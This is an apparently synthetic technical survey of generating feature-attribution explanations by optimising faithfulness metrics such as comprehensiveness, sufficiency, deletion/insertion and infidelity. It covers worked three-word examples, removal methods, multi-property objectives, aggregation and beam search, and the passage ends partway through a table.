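# Generating explanations by optimising faithfulness metrics: search, gradient methods and the gaming of metrics

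## What it means to optimise an explanation

In machine learning, an explanation of a prediction is an account of what led a model to its output, such as the words in a film review that pushed a classifier towards "positive" or the part of a photograph that led to the label "cow". Modern neural networks have too many parameters for anyone to read such an account off them directly, so researchers have developed many procedures that produce explanations, and they compare these procedures using numerical scores. A faithfulness metric is a score that measures how well an explanation reflects what the model relied on. Most researchers use it to test explanations they have already produced, but others optimise it directly by looking for the explanation with the best score.

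The target model is the model whose behaviour is to be explained, and an explainer is any procedure or trained network that produces explanations of it. Many explanations are attributions, which score or rank each input feature (a word, a pixel, a region) by its importance to a particular output. Others are written sentences, or descriptions of the components inside a network that carry out a computation. Attributions are the natural place to begin because they can be tested simply, by removing the highest-ranked features and seeing what happens to the output.

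### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Earlier work often conflated the two, but an explanation can have either property without the other.

A faithful explanation can look odd. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examines a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, the influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appears in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belong to the atheism class. The influential words are worthless as an argument about religion, but they show how the classifier reached its answer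 and why it would fail on other texts.

Jacovi and Goldberg imagine the opposite case, in which a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Although the highlights are random, people who use the system will get better at deciding when to accept the model's answer, because the nicer-looking explanations accompany the correct answers. The practical worry is that someone like a judge will read an explanation of a recidivism prediction and take it for the model's reasoning.

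Faithfulness also differs from correctness. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2022) cites Camburu's definition, under which a faithful explanation describes the target model's decision process, whereas a sound argument for solving the task exists independently of any model. If a model reaches the right answer through a flawed process, a faithful explanation has to show that process.

Measurements also show the gap between plausible and faithful explanations. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) assembled seven text datasets in which human annotators had marked the passages that support each answer. On the film reviews, they compared LIME, an explainer that fits a simple model around one input, with attention weights, which are numbers inside the model that set how strongly it draws on each word. Attention agreed better with the human markings (the area under the precision-recall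 curve was 0.417, against 0.280 for LIME). But removing the words that LIME ranked highly cut the model's confidence by more, an average of 0.187 against 0.129 for attention.

### Why the metrics remove features

Faithfulness can rarely be measured directly, by comparing an explanation with the model's real reasoning. As Zhou and Shah (2022) point out in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, people want explanations because they do not know that reasoning. Human judgement cannot replace the comparison. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a person able to judge faithfulness would already understand the model. Human annotations of the "right" evidence also fall short, because they reflect what people think the model should do. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, give the example of a classifier that recognises a car by the road under it. An explanation that highlights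 the road is accurate, but it scores lower when compared with a box that a human drew around the car.

As a partial exception, researchers can plant an artificial cue in the training data and check whether explainers recover it, but this tests only the kinds of cue that someone can plant. Little has changed for ordinary models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) still treats the available measures as proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

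For attributions, the usual proxy is an intervention. Researchers remove a feature from the input, run the model again and record the change in the output, on the principle that changing an important feature should have a large effect. The rule for taking the feature out is called the removal method. With text, researchers often just delete the word. A pixel can't simply be deleted from an image, so it is replaced with a substitute, such as a constant grey, a blur or the average colour over the training images. None of these is entirely neutral. Petsiuk and colleagues note that an oval region on a plain canvas may lead a classifier to predict "balloon".

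Removal tests also assume that some parts of the input matter more to the model than others, and that their contributions are independent of one another. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption and report that the literature relies on it, without endorsing it themselves. They also ask for a graded notion of faithfulness in place of a yes-or-no verdict, since any explanation simplifies and so loses something. Optimisation needs a graded notion too, because it requires choosing the better of two imperfect explanations.

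### The usual explainers

Most explainers in common use start from an idea of what importance means and never consult a faithfulness metric.

The plain gradient method measures how strongly the output responds to a very small change in a feature. For text, this is the length of the gradient with respect to a word's embedding, the list of numbers the model uses to represent the word. Integrated gradients adds up such gradients along a straight line from a reference input, such as an all-zero embedding, to the actual input. Occlusion removes a single feature and records the change in the prediction.

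LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, repeatedly removes random groups of features, records the model's outputs and fits a linear model to them, giving more weight to samples close to the original input. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value from game theory. It averages the change in the model's output from adding a feature, over every possible order of adding the features.

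LIME minimises the error of its own linear fit near the input, but researchers later compare it with rival explainers on removal metrics, which measure something different. Zhou and Shah call such explainers heuristic.

### Four metrics

Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the target model gives to the output in question, for an input $x$ with $L$ features. An attribution puts the features in order of importance. Write $\tilde{x}^{(l)}$ for the input without its $l$ most important features, and $\hat{x}^{(l)}$ for the input with only those $l$ features. In the form that Zhou and Shah use, comprehensiveness is

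$$\kappa = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\left[f(x)-f(\tilde{x}^{(l)})\right]$$

and sufficiency is

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\left[f(x)-f(\hat{x}^{(l)})\right].$$

Comprehensiveness, $\kappa$, is the average drop in the model's confidence as the important features are removed one after another, so higher is better. Sufficiency, $\sigma$, is the average drop when the model receives only the important features, so lower is better. Zhou and Shah combine the two into a single number, the difference $\Delta = \kappa - \sigma$.

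The details vary between papers. DeYoung and colleagues first define both metrics for one fixed set of highlighted words, then average over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) averages sufficiency over 5, 10, 20 and 50%. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better. Either metric can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident, on average, after losing the features that were supposed to support its answer.

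Work on images mostly uses the deletion and insertion scores of Petsiuk and colleagues. They plot the model's probability against the fraction of pixels removed, or added, in order of importance, and take the area under the curve. Yoshikawa and Iwata (2023), in *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers*, write the areas as averages over $S$ steps. In the notation above,

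$$\mathrm{Del} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} f(\tilde{x}^{(s)}), \qquad \mathrm{Ins} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} f(\hat{x}^{(s)}).$$

A good explanation has a low deletion score, because the probability should fall quickly as pixels are removed, and a high insertion score, because it should rise quickly as they are restored. $S$ can equal the number of pixels, but some studies stop after a smaller share of them, such as 30% or 50%, because a few pixels are often enough for a correct classification.

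These scores are close relatives of the text metrics. If $S = L$ and the removal method is the same, a little algebra gives

$$\kappa = \frac{L}{L+1}\left[f(x)-\mathrm{Del}\right].$$

For a given model and input, the order with the highest comprehensiveness also has the lowest deletion score. Sufficiency and insertion correspond in the same way, apart from a constant for the empty input. But in practice the removal methods often differ. Petsiuk and colleagues set pixels to a constant value for deletion but start from a blurred image for insertion, so the two curves measure the model's behaviour on quite different images.

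### A three-word example

For example, a film review might consist of three words, "great" (A), "superb" (B) and "slow" (C). A classifier gives each combination of these words the following probability of being "positive", where "nothing" is an empty text.

| nothing | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The probability for the full review is 0.80. Suppose an explainer ranks the words A, B, C, from most to least important. The next table shows both metrics at each step, where each drop is 0.80 minus the probability beside it.

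| $l$ | After removing the top $l$ words | Drop | Keeping only the top $l$ words | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ABC: 0.80 | 0.00 | nothing: 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1 | BC: 0.60 | 0.20 | A: 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 2 | C: 0.20 | 0.60 | AB: 0.90 | −0.10 |
| 3 | nothing: 0.50 | 0.30 | ABC: 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Average | | 0.275 | | 0.05 |

Comprehensiveness is 0.275, sufficiency is 0.05 and the difference is 0.225. The negative entry comes from "great superb", which the classifier scores higher than the full review because it omits "slow".

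With the ranking reversed to C, B, A, removing "slow" first raises the probability to 0.90, removing "superb" as well returns it to 0.80, and removing everything lowers it to 0.50. The drops are 0, −0.10, 0 and 0.30, so comprehensiveness is 0.05. Keeping words in the same order gives a probability of 0.50 with no words, 0.20 with "slow", 0.60 with "slow" and "superb", and 0.80 with the full text. The drops are 0.30, 0.60, 0.20 and 0, so sufficiency is 0.275, and comprehensiveness minus sufficiency is −0.225.

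The comprehensiveness and sufficiency values have swapped. Reversing a ranking always has this effect if the removal method stays the same, because removing words in one order produces the same texts as adding them in the opposite order.

The order A, B, C also scores better than C, B, A on both deletion, where lower is better, and insertion, where higher is better. For A, B, C, the deletion score is the average of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.50, or 0.433, and the insertion score is the average of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.80, or 0.833. For C, B, A, the scores are 0.733 and 0.533.

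The example also breaks the linearity assumption. On its own, "superb" raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.80, but it adds only 0.10 once "great" is present. The two words overlap, so neither has one fixed contribution. Occlusion removes one word at a time from the full review, which gives "great" a value of 0.20, "superb" 0.10 and "slow" −0.10. SHAP averages over all six orders of adding the words. "Great" adds 0.30 in the two orders where it comes first, 0.10 when only "superb" precedes it, 0.50 when only "slow" does, and 0.20 in the two orders where it comes last, for an average of 0.267. "Superb" averages 0.217 and "slow" −0.183, and the three values add up to 0.30, the difference between the probabilities for the full review and the empty text. (Here removal means deleting the word, a simplification of SHAP's own rule for absent features.) The gradient methods need access to the inside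 of the model, so they can't be computed from these eight probabilities alone.

### Defining the explanation by its score

Occlusion and SHAP both rank the words A, B, C. That ranking also has the highest difference of the six possible ones, with B, A, C next at 0.200. Ignoring the metric when designing the explainer therefore does no harm in this small case, but it might with longer inputs. If a review contains several synonyms, removing any one of them may barely change the prediction. Occlusion will then give each of them a value near zero, even though the prediction depends on them as a group.

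Zhou and Shah draw a blunt conclusion from this kind of mismatch. If researchers accept a metric as the measure of quality, they could skip the heuristic and define the explanation as whatever scores best:

$$e^{*} = \arg\max_{e}\; m(x, e),$$

where $m$ is the metric, with its sign set so that higher is better, and $e$ ranges over all possible attributions for the input. In the example, with $m = \Delta$, the explanation is A, B, C by definition.

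An explainer can compute its own score on a removal metric before it returns an explanation, because the metric uses only the input, the explanation and the target model, all of which the explainer has. Accuracy, by contrast, compares a model's prediction with a correct label that the model does not receive, so the model cannot simply maximise its accuracy on a new input. Researchers had to use proxies such as removal metrics because explanations have no ground truth, and explainers can optimise these proxies directly for the same reason.

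There are three main ways to find a high-scoring explanation. Black-box search tries candidates and keeps the better ones, using only the target model's outputs. Zhou and Shah do this with beam search, which builds up several promising rankings in parallel. Gradient optimisation follows derivatives of the score, computed by backpropagation through the target model. Because a ranking changes in jumps, the exact score has no useful derivatives, so this method needs a smooth approximation of it, called a relaxation. The third way is to train a network, called an explainer, on many inputs to produce high-scoring explanations, after which it handles each new input in one pass. Search and gradient optimisation repeat their computation for every input, whereas a trained explainer does most of it in advance.

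All three approaches normally leave the target model unchanged and change only the explanation. Yoshikawa and Iwata instead fine-tune the target model so that existing explainers, including LIME, get better insertion and deletion scores on it. The resulting explanations describe the fine-tuned model, so better scores do not show that anyone understands the original model better.

Whichever component one adjusts, the score remains a proxy for faithfulness, and it can rise when faithfulness does not. This is called metric gaming. For example, Hsia and colleagues greatly increased a model's comprehensiveness score while its predictions and explanations on ordinary test inputs stayed the same.

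## Choosing the metric and turning it into an objective

Defining an explanation as whatever maximises $m(x, e)$ is useful only once researchers have chosen $m$. They have to decide whether the metric should depend on the values in an attribution or only on their order, how to remove features, and whether to optimise faithfulness alone or alongside other properties. Each decision can change which explanation scores best, and some also determine which optimisation methods will work.

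### Rankings and values

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend only on the order of the features. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 for "great", "superb" and "slow" do as well as scores of 0.9, 0.8 and −5, because both give the same order for removing the words. Zhou and Shah call a metric value-agnostic, or ranking-only, if it gives the same value to any two attributions with the same ranking. For an input with $L$ features, such a metric has at most $L!$ different values, so a computer could in principle try every ordering, but this is practical only for very short texts. The sentences in Zhou and Shah's experiments average 19 words, and 19 words have about $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ orderings.

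A second property, additivity, makes the search manageable. A metric is additive if

$$m(x,e)=\sum_{l=0}^{L}h(x,e^{(l)}),$$

where $e^{(l)}$ contains the attribution values of the $l$ most important features and nothing else. Taken literally, this condition excludes very little, since the last term contains the whole explanation and could hold the entire metric. It helps only when the earlier terms separate good beginnings from bad ones. They do so for the three-word review. Before division by $L+1$, the term for $l=1$ in comprehensiveness minus sufficiency is 0.20 if "great" comes first, 0.10 if "superb" does and −0.70 if "slow" does, whatever the order of the other words. An algorithm such as beam search can therefore set aside the rankings that begin with "slow" without completing them.

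Some metrics that depend only on the ranking of features have no useful partial sums. One such metric restores the features from least to most important and uses a rank correlation over the whole sequence to measure how steadily the model's confidence rises. For these metrics, Zhou and Shah suggest simulated annealing, which repeatedly alters a complete ranking and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck in a local optimum.

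A ranking-only metric also can't show whether a feature supports the prediction or counts against it. Zhou and Shah add this information afterwards by shifting all the scores up or down until their signs agree as well as possible with those from occlusion, a heuristic explainer. The metric therefore determines only the order of the features.

Other metrics do depend on the values. The best known is infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, introduced. Let $I$ be a random change to the input, so that the model receives $x - I$ in place of $x$, and let $\phi$ be the vector of attribution values. Then

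$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(I^{\top}\phi-\left[f(x)-f(x-I)\right]\right)^{2}\right].$$

Infidelity measures how well the attribution predicts the drop in confidence when words are removed. If each word is either present (1) or absent (0), $I^{\top}\phi$ is the sum of the removed words' values, and infidelity is the average squared difference between this sum and the actual drop, so lower is better. Doubling every value leaves comprehensiveness unchanged but usually changes infidelity. Because infidelity varies smoothly with $\phi$, one can minimise it by gradient descent or with a formula.

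The two kinds of metric can disagree about the same pair of explanations. In the film review, one explanation scores "great" 3, "superb" 2 and "slow" 1, and has a comprehensiveness of 0.275. Another gives the same words 0.21, 0.26 and −0.19, which puts "superb" first and lowers comprehensiveness to 0.25. But the second explanation is far better on infidelity, because the first implies that removing "great" will lower a probability by 3, more than the largest possible drop of 1. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that such reversals are possible for every pair among infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They conclude that the choice of metric partly determines which explanation counts as more faithful, so it is not a neutral decision about measurement.

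### How features are removed

Removal metrics also depend on the removal method. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compared five such methods for text.

| Removal method | What happens to a removed token |
|---|---|
| Attention mask | The other tokens can no longer draw on it |
| Mask token | A special placeholder takes its place |
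| Slicing out | The text closes up around the gap |
| Zero vector | A vector of zeros replaces its embedding |
| Marginalising | A language model proposes replacements, and the prediction averages over them |

Hase and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa, two language models common at the time, with ten random seeds each on two tasks: SNLI, judging how one sentence bears on the truth of another, and SST-2, classifying film-review sentences by sentiment. The researchers then removed a random 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) and measured accuracy, which they used as a proxy for how far the altered texts lay from the training data. Every removal method was applied to the same tokens, so any difference in accuracy came from the method.

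The attention mask and the mask token did best. On SNLI, the better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.61 points for BERT and 5.48 points for RoBERTa. Zero vectors did up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token for BERT on SST-2, and marginalising was regularly more than 10 points behind the best method. Slicing out, the deletion method Zhou and Shah use, trailed the attention mask by up to 4.72 points for RoBERTa on SST-2. Hase and colleagues recommend the attention mask or the mask token for ordinarily trained models, but they would prefer to train the model on masked inputs too. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes such training in its definition of a faithful attribution.

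They illustrate the problem with off-distribution inputs with a small example. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify the sentiment of single words, then explains a prediction by replacing the word with the mask token. Every explanation depends on the model's output for an input containing only the mask token, which never occurred in training. That output will mostly reflect the initial random weights and the training settings. The explanation therefore largely fails to show what the model learned from data, which is what people expect it to show.

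However, accuracy is an imperfect guide to choosing a removal method. A method can preserve accuracy because the altered texts resemble the model's training data, or because it leaves some of the information in place. For example, a mask token still shows that a word was at that position.

The removal method still affects scores on newer models. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tests five sets of word attributions on 100 examples with a small decision model. On one task, replacing words with a mask token instead of deleting them lowered the comprehensiveness of one SHAP variant from 0.664 to 0.598 and that of another from 0.658 to 0.584. LIME and the two SHAP variants did better than occlusion and random attributions under both methods, so the broad order of the explainers changed less than their scores.

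In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They replaced the removed pixels with noise, constants, local averages, shuffled pixels or versions of the image that kept only part of its frequency content. Here too, the ranking of the methods depended heavily on the replacement values, so someone could choose values that favour a particular method.

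They analyse the problem in a linear model, where the best ranking can be calculated by hand. Let $f(x) = w^{\top}x + b$, a weighted sum of pixel values. Setting pixel $i$ to zero lowers the output by $w_i x_i$, so the deletion score is lowest when the pixels with the largest $w_i x_i$ are removed first. Gradient-times-input, which multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value, gives this ranking, as do integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE, an explainer from Petsiuk and colleagues that averages outputs over random masks. If one adds noise to the pixel instead of setting it to zero, the expected change is $w_i$ times the average noise, which does not depend on the pixel's value.

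For example, suppose two pixels have values 6 and 1 and weights 1 and 2, which give an output of 8. Setting the first pixel to zero lowers the output to 2, while setting the second to zero lowers it only to 6, so the first pixel is more important. But adding noise that lowers a pixel by 0.5 on average gives an average output of 7.5 for the first pixel and 7 for the second, so the second is now more important, which matches the plain gradient's ranking. Picard and colleagues state their result for noise between 0 and 1, which raises the pixel values. With that noise, removing the pixels with the smallest weights first gives the lowest deletion score, which is the reverse of the gradient's order. Their main point still holds after this correction, because two common reference values lead to different pixel rankings for the same linear model.

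Insertion looks more stable than deletion in their experiments, but the reason is worrying. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of reference values, and on average it accumulates 80% of its score while the image is still off-distribution. Deletion accumulates most of its score on more ordinary images. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, the image counterpart of Zhou and Shah's combined metric, did not remove the dependence on reference values.

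A good reference value should remove the information in a region without making the image too unusual. Picard and colleagues measured removal by the fall in the model's raw output scores, and unusualness by the distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. The existing reference values that removed more information also produced more unusual images. Filling the region with a generative model doesn't solve the problem, because it can leave the information in place. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the generative model will fill the background with snow again.

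They propose computing a reference image for each target model. An optimiser searches for an image that brings the activations in the model's second-to-last layer to zero while keeping the frequency content typical of natural photographs. This image achieved a better trade-off than the alternatives they tested. However, the search may not find the best image, and the result differs between models, so scores computed with it are harder to compare across models than scores computed with plain grey.

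### One property or several

Faithfulness is not the only thing people want from an explanation. User studies that Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, cite found that people auditing a model did better with faithful explanations. For "what if" questions, explanations that change little between similar inputs helped more. Tadesse and colleagues therefore minimise a weighted sum of losses,

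$$E^{*}=\arg\min_{E}\sum_i \lambda_i\,\mathcal{L}_i(E;f),$$

where each $\mathcal{L}_i$ measures the lack of one property and the user sets the weights $\lambda_i$. For $N$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with attributions $w_1, \dots, w_N$, the main losses are as follows.

| Property | Loss | What keeps it low |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | $\sum_n \lVert w_n-\nabla f(x_n)\rVert_2^2$ | Attributions match the model's gradients |
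| Robustness | $\sum_{n,n'} S_{nn'}\lVert w_n-w_{n'}\rVert_2^2$ | Similar inputs get similar attributions |
| Smoothness | $\sum_n\sum_{d,d'}\tilde S_{dd'}(w_{n,d}-w_{n,d'})^2$ | Similar features, such as nearby pixels, get similar values |
| Complexity | $\sum_n \lVert w_n\rVert_1$ | Few features get large values |

The matrices $S$ and $\tilde S$ record how similar two inputs or two features are. Tadesse and colleagues point out that no explanation can do best on all four properties unless the model has constant gradients, meaning it is linear. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) describes a similar conflict for image models, where techniques that smooth an explanation make it less faithful to the original network.

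If all the inputs are known in advance, the problem is a quadratic programme, a standard kind of optimisation with efficient solvers. The first three losses are sums of squares of linear expressions in the unknown attributions. If no weight is negative and faithfulness has a positive weight, the weighted sum of these losses is bowl-shaped and has a single minimum. Complexity uses absolute values, which a solver can handle with extra variables and linear constraints.

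A case with one feature and two similar inputs shows how the weights work. Suppose the gradients at the two inputs are 1 and 3. The objective is

$$(w_1-1)^2+(w_2-3)^2+\lambda(w_1-w_2)^2.$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the best attributions are the gradients. With $\lambda = 0.5$, they are 1.5 and 2.5, and as $\lambda$ grows, both approach 2. The user knows how much faithfulness they give up and how much robustness they gain in return.

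New inputs that arrive one at a time are harder to explain, because robustness ties each explanation to those of similar inputs, which depend in turn on their own neighbours. Explaining each input in isolation can produce explanations that contradict one another. Tadesse and colleagues therefore solve for a function $E(x)$ that assigns an attribution to every input. They show that this is equivalent to Gaussian process regression, a method that infers an unknown function from noisy observations. The gradients act as the observations, and the similarities between inputs and features determine how strongly the function's values at different points are correlated. The most probable function is the solution to the optimisation problem.

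Tadesse and colleagues tested their method on simple mathematical functions, small neural networks and the image classifier ResNet-50. They mainly compared it with LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over random points near the input. People often adjust the size of SmoothGrad's neighbourhood to get more robust explanations, but for a cubic function this made no difference to the robustness loss. On an ImageNet photograph, changing the neighbourhood traded faithfulness against robustness but never optimised smoothness. Tadesse and colleagues could reach a wide range of balances by changing the weights, though for some functions they only matched the losses of LIME and SmoothGrad.

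These results show that the method can reduce the chosen losses, but little more, because the comparison measures the same quantities that the method minimises. For example, SHAP's losses were so much higher that the researchers consider the comparison unreasonable, since SHAP's values are shares of an output and were never meant to match gradients.

The definition of faithfulness matters as much as its weight in the objective. Tadesse and colleagues also try a loss that is minimised when $w_n^{\top}x_n$ equals $f(x_n)$. For a single input with many features, this is one equation with many unknowns, so infinitely many attributions satisfy it, including some that put all the importance on one arbitrary non-zero feature. Which attribution the method returns would then depend on the other losses.

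### When the best explanation is already known

Some metrics can be optimised without a search. Zhou and Shah prove that occlusion is optimal for two of the metrics in their collection. One of these, the deletion rank correlation, compares the attribution's ranking of the features with their ranking by how much confidence drops when each is removed on its own. Occlusion uses these drops as its attribution, so the two rankings are identical and the correlation is 1, the highest possible value.

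The other metric measures whether removing the most important word changes the model's decision. Occlusion gives the top rank to the word whose removal most lowers the probability of the predicted class. With two classes, the decision flips when this probability falls below one half, so if removing any single word flips it, removing the top-ranked word does too. This is not guaranteed with three classes. Suppose the probabilities are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Removing one word gives 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32, which lowers the first probability the most but leaves the decision unchanged. Removing another gives 0.42, 0.50 and 0.08, a smaller drop that changes the decision.

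If Tadesse and colleagues' gradient-matching objective contains only the faithfulness loss, the plain gradient is optimal, because setting every attribution equal to it brings the loss to zero. The gradient here means the full list of signed derivatives. Some text explainers take only its length for each word, which discards its direction.

Infidelity has a known optimum for every suitable choice of perturbations. Yeh and colleagues' formula simplifies to

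$$\phi^{*}=\left(\mathbb{E}\left[II^{\top}\right]\right)^{-1}\mathbb{E}\left[I\left(f(x)-f(x-I)\right)\right],$$

which is the least-squares solution familiar from linear regression, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also notes. The answer depends on the distribution of $I$. If the perturbations remove one word at a time, the formula returns occlusion. If they remove random groups of words, it returns something else. The next table gives the infidelity of three attributions for the film review, first when each single word is equally likely to go, then when each of the seven possible groups is.

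| Attribution | "great" | "superb" | "slow" | Infidelity, single words | Infidelity, all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.200 | 0.100 | −0.100 | 0 | 0.0157 |
| SHAP | 0.267 | 0.217 | −0.183 | 0.0083 | 0.0067 |
| Least squares on all groups | 0.263 | 0.213 | −0.188 | 0.0081 | 0.0066 |

Occlusion gets a perfect score on one version of the metric and clearly the worst score on the other, although all three attributions rank the words identically. If the perturbation always removes the whole text, the matrix in the formula has no inverse and many attributions are optimal. Yeh and colleagues show that an attribution is then optimal exactly when it is complete, meaning that its values add up to the total change in output. SHAP is complete by construction, and so is an attribution that gives the entire 0.30 to "slow".

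Several explainers can tie for the best score on a metric. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) studies a metric that removes groups of features and correlates their summed attributions with the drop in output. When the part of the model being explained is linear, gradient-times-input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all reach a correlation of 1. Ranking them therefore requires testing on nonlinear parts of a model or using another metric.

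### Combining existing attributions

Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, look for the best weighted average of attributions that other explainers have already produced. Given $k$ attributions $\phi^1, \dots, \phi^k$, they choose non-negative weights $\omega_i$ that add up to 1 and use

$$\phi^{\omega}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\omega_i\phi^i.$$

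Finding the weights is again a quadratic programme when the metric is infidelity or a squared measure of how much an explanation changes under small changes to the input. The programme has only $k$ unknowns (seven in the main experiments), whereas optimising the attribution directly would need one for every pixel.

Averaging helps because the errors of different explainers can cancel. Suppose removing some pixels lowers the output by 0.3, and one attribution predicts a drop of 0.2 and another a drop of 0.4. Each has a squared error of 0.01, but their equally weighted average has no error. Decker and colleagues prove that the loss of the combination equals the weighted average of the individual losses minus a term that grows with how much the attributions disagree. This result alone guarantees an improvement only over that average loss. But the optimiser can also put all the weight on one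 attribution, so the optimal combination is never worse than the best single attribution. In practice, Decker and colleagues estimate the weights from a sample of $m$ perturbations, and the possible shortfall from the optimum shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$.

They fitted the weights for each ImageNet photograph using 50 perturbations and evaluated the result on 200 new ones. On the image classifier ResNet18, the combination optimised for infidelity scored 2.595, compared with 2.916 for the best single attribution. Although they blurred pixels during optimisation, the combination still had the lowest infidelity of all the methods when they replaced pixels with zeros or with the image's average colour.

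The gain did not fully carry over to a different kind of metric. When Decker and colleagues removed the 10% of pixels with the highest attributions and measured the change in the model's confidence, the combination optimised for infidelity scored −2.66 (lower is better), worse than the −3.09 of guided backpropagation, one of the single attributions in the mix. The best result, −3.36, came from a combination optimised for robustness alone. The improvement on infidelity therefore carried over better to a different removal method than to a metric that measures something else. Decker and colleagues also acknowledge that combinations inherit any weakness that all their ingredients share.

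### Choosing a metric as choosing an explainer

Choosing a faithfulness metric can determine which explanation scores best. Occlusion, or anything that ranks features identically, scores best on deletion rank correlation. The plain gradient scores best on gradient matching, and a least-squares fit that depends on the perturbations scores best on infidelity. A benchmark that compares explainers on one of these metrics therefore mostly measures how close each one comes to an explanation that is already known.

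Zhou and Shah note that, conversely, one can construct a metric on which any given explainer scores best. The metric scores each explanation by how close it is to that explainer's output. A high score is therefore evidence of faithfulness only to the extent that there are independent reasons to trust the metric.

Shanklin and colleagues look for such reasons in how the explanation will be used. In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit must state its principal reasons. One bank has proposed selecting them by ranking fixed-length lists according to their average contribution under a variant of SHAP. Shanklin and colleagues compare this proposal with the form of the notice, the rules on its contents and the purpose of giving applicants reasons. They find support for some of the bank's choices, but others remain open, so even a detailed legal setting only narrows the choice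 of metric.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency remain attractive because they test groups of features, so they can detect synonyms that occlusion misses. But no known formula gives the ranking that optimises them for a deep network, so anyone who uses them as the objective has to search for that ranking.

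## Searching with the model's outputs alone

Black-box search needs only the target model's outputs, so it also works on models that have no useful gradients or whose owners do not share them. One demonstration in the software Zhou and Shah released explains a random forest (a collection of decision trees) that predicts people's income from details such as their age. The number of candidate explanations limits the approach.

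### Counting the candidates

Zhou and Shah conclude that exhaustive search is impossible for a sentence of 19 words, and it is, if one compares all $L!$ rankings one by one. But comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend only on the model's outputs for subsets of the words, and there are far fewer subsets than rankings. Let $V$ be the set of all the words, $S$ the set of the $l$ top-ranked words, and $f(S)$ the model's probability when it receives only the words in $S$. Before division by $L+1$, the term for $S$ in comprehensiveness minus sufficiency is

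$$h(S)=\left[f(V)-f(V\setminus S)\right]-\left[f(V)-f(S)\right]=f(S)-f(V\setminus S).$$

The order of the words inside $S$ makes no difference to this term. An exact algorithm can therefore work from small subsets to large ones and store only the best score for each:

$$\mathrm{best}(S)=h(S)+\max_{i\in S}\,\mathrm{best}(S\setminus\{i\}).$$

This takes $2^L$ model calls, or 524,288 for 19 words, which is a lot for one explanation but feasible. An image divided into 49 regions would need about $5.6\times10^{14}$ calls, and one divided into 196 patches about $10^{59}$. For anything much larger than a short text, a search can cover only some of the candidates and may miss the best one.

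### Beam search

Zhou and Shah's algorithm builds rankings from the most important word down and keeps a limited number of unfinished rankings, called the beam. The algorithm has ten lines, shown below.

1. Take a beam width $B$, a metric $m$ and a text of $L$ words.
2. Create an empty explanation, with one blank entry for each word.
3. Put this explanation in the beam.
4. For $l = 1, 2, \dots, L$, carry out lines 5 and 6.
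5. Replace each explanation in the beam with all its extensions. An extension writes the value $L-l+1$ in one blank entry, so the first word chosen gets $L$, the next gets $L-1$, and so on.
6. Calculate the partial score of every extension and keep the best $B$.
7. End the loop once no entry is blank.
8. Take the explanation with the highest score.
9. Shift all its values by the same amount to fit the signs from occlusion.
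10. Return the result.

The next table shows the algorithm running with a width of 1 on the three-word film review, where A is "great", B is "superb" and C is "slow".

| Step | Top-ranked words | Probability with only these words | Probability without them | $h(S)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 1 | B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 1 | C | 0.20 | 0.90 | −0.70 |
| 2 | A, B | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
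| 2 | A, C | 0.70 | 0.80 | −0.10 |

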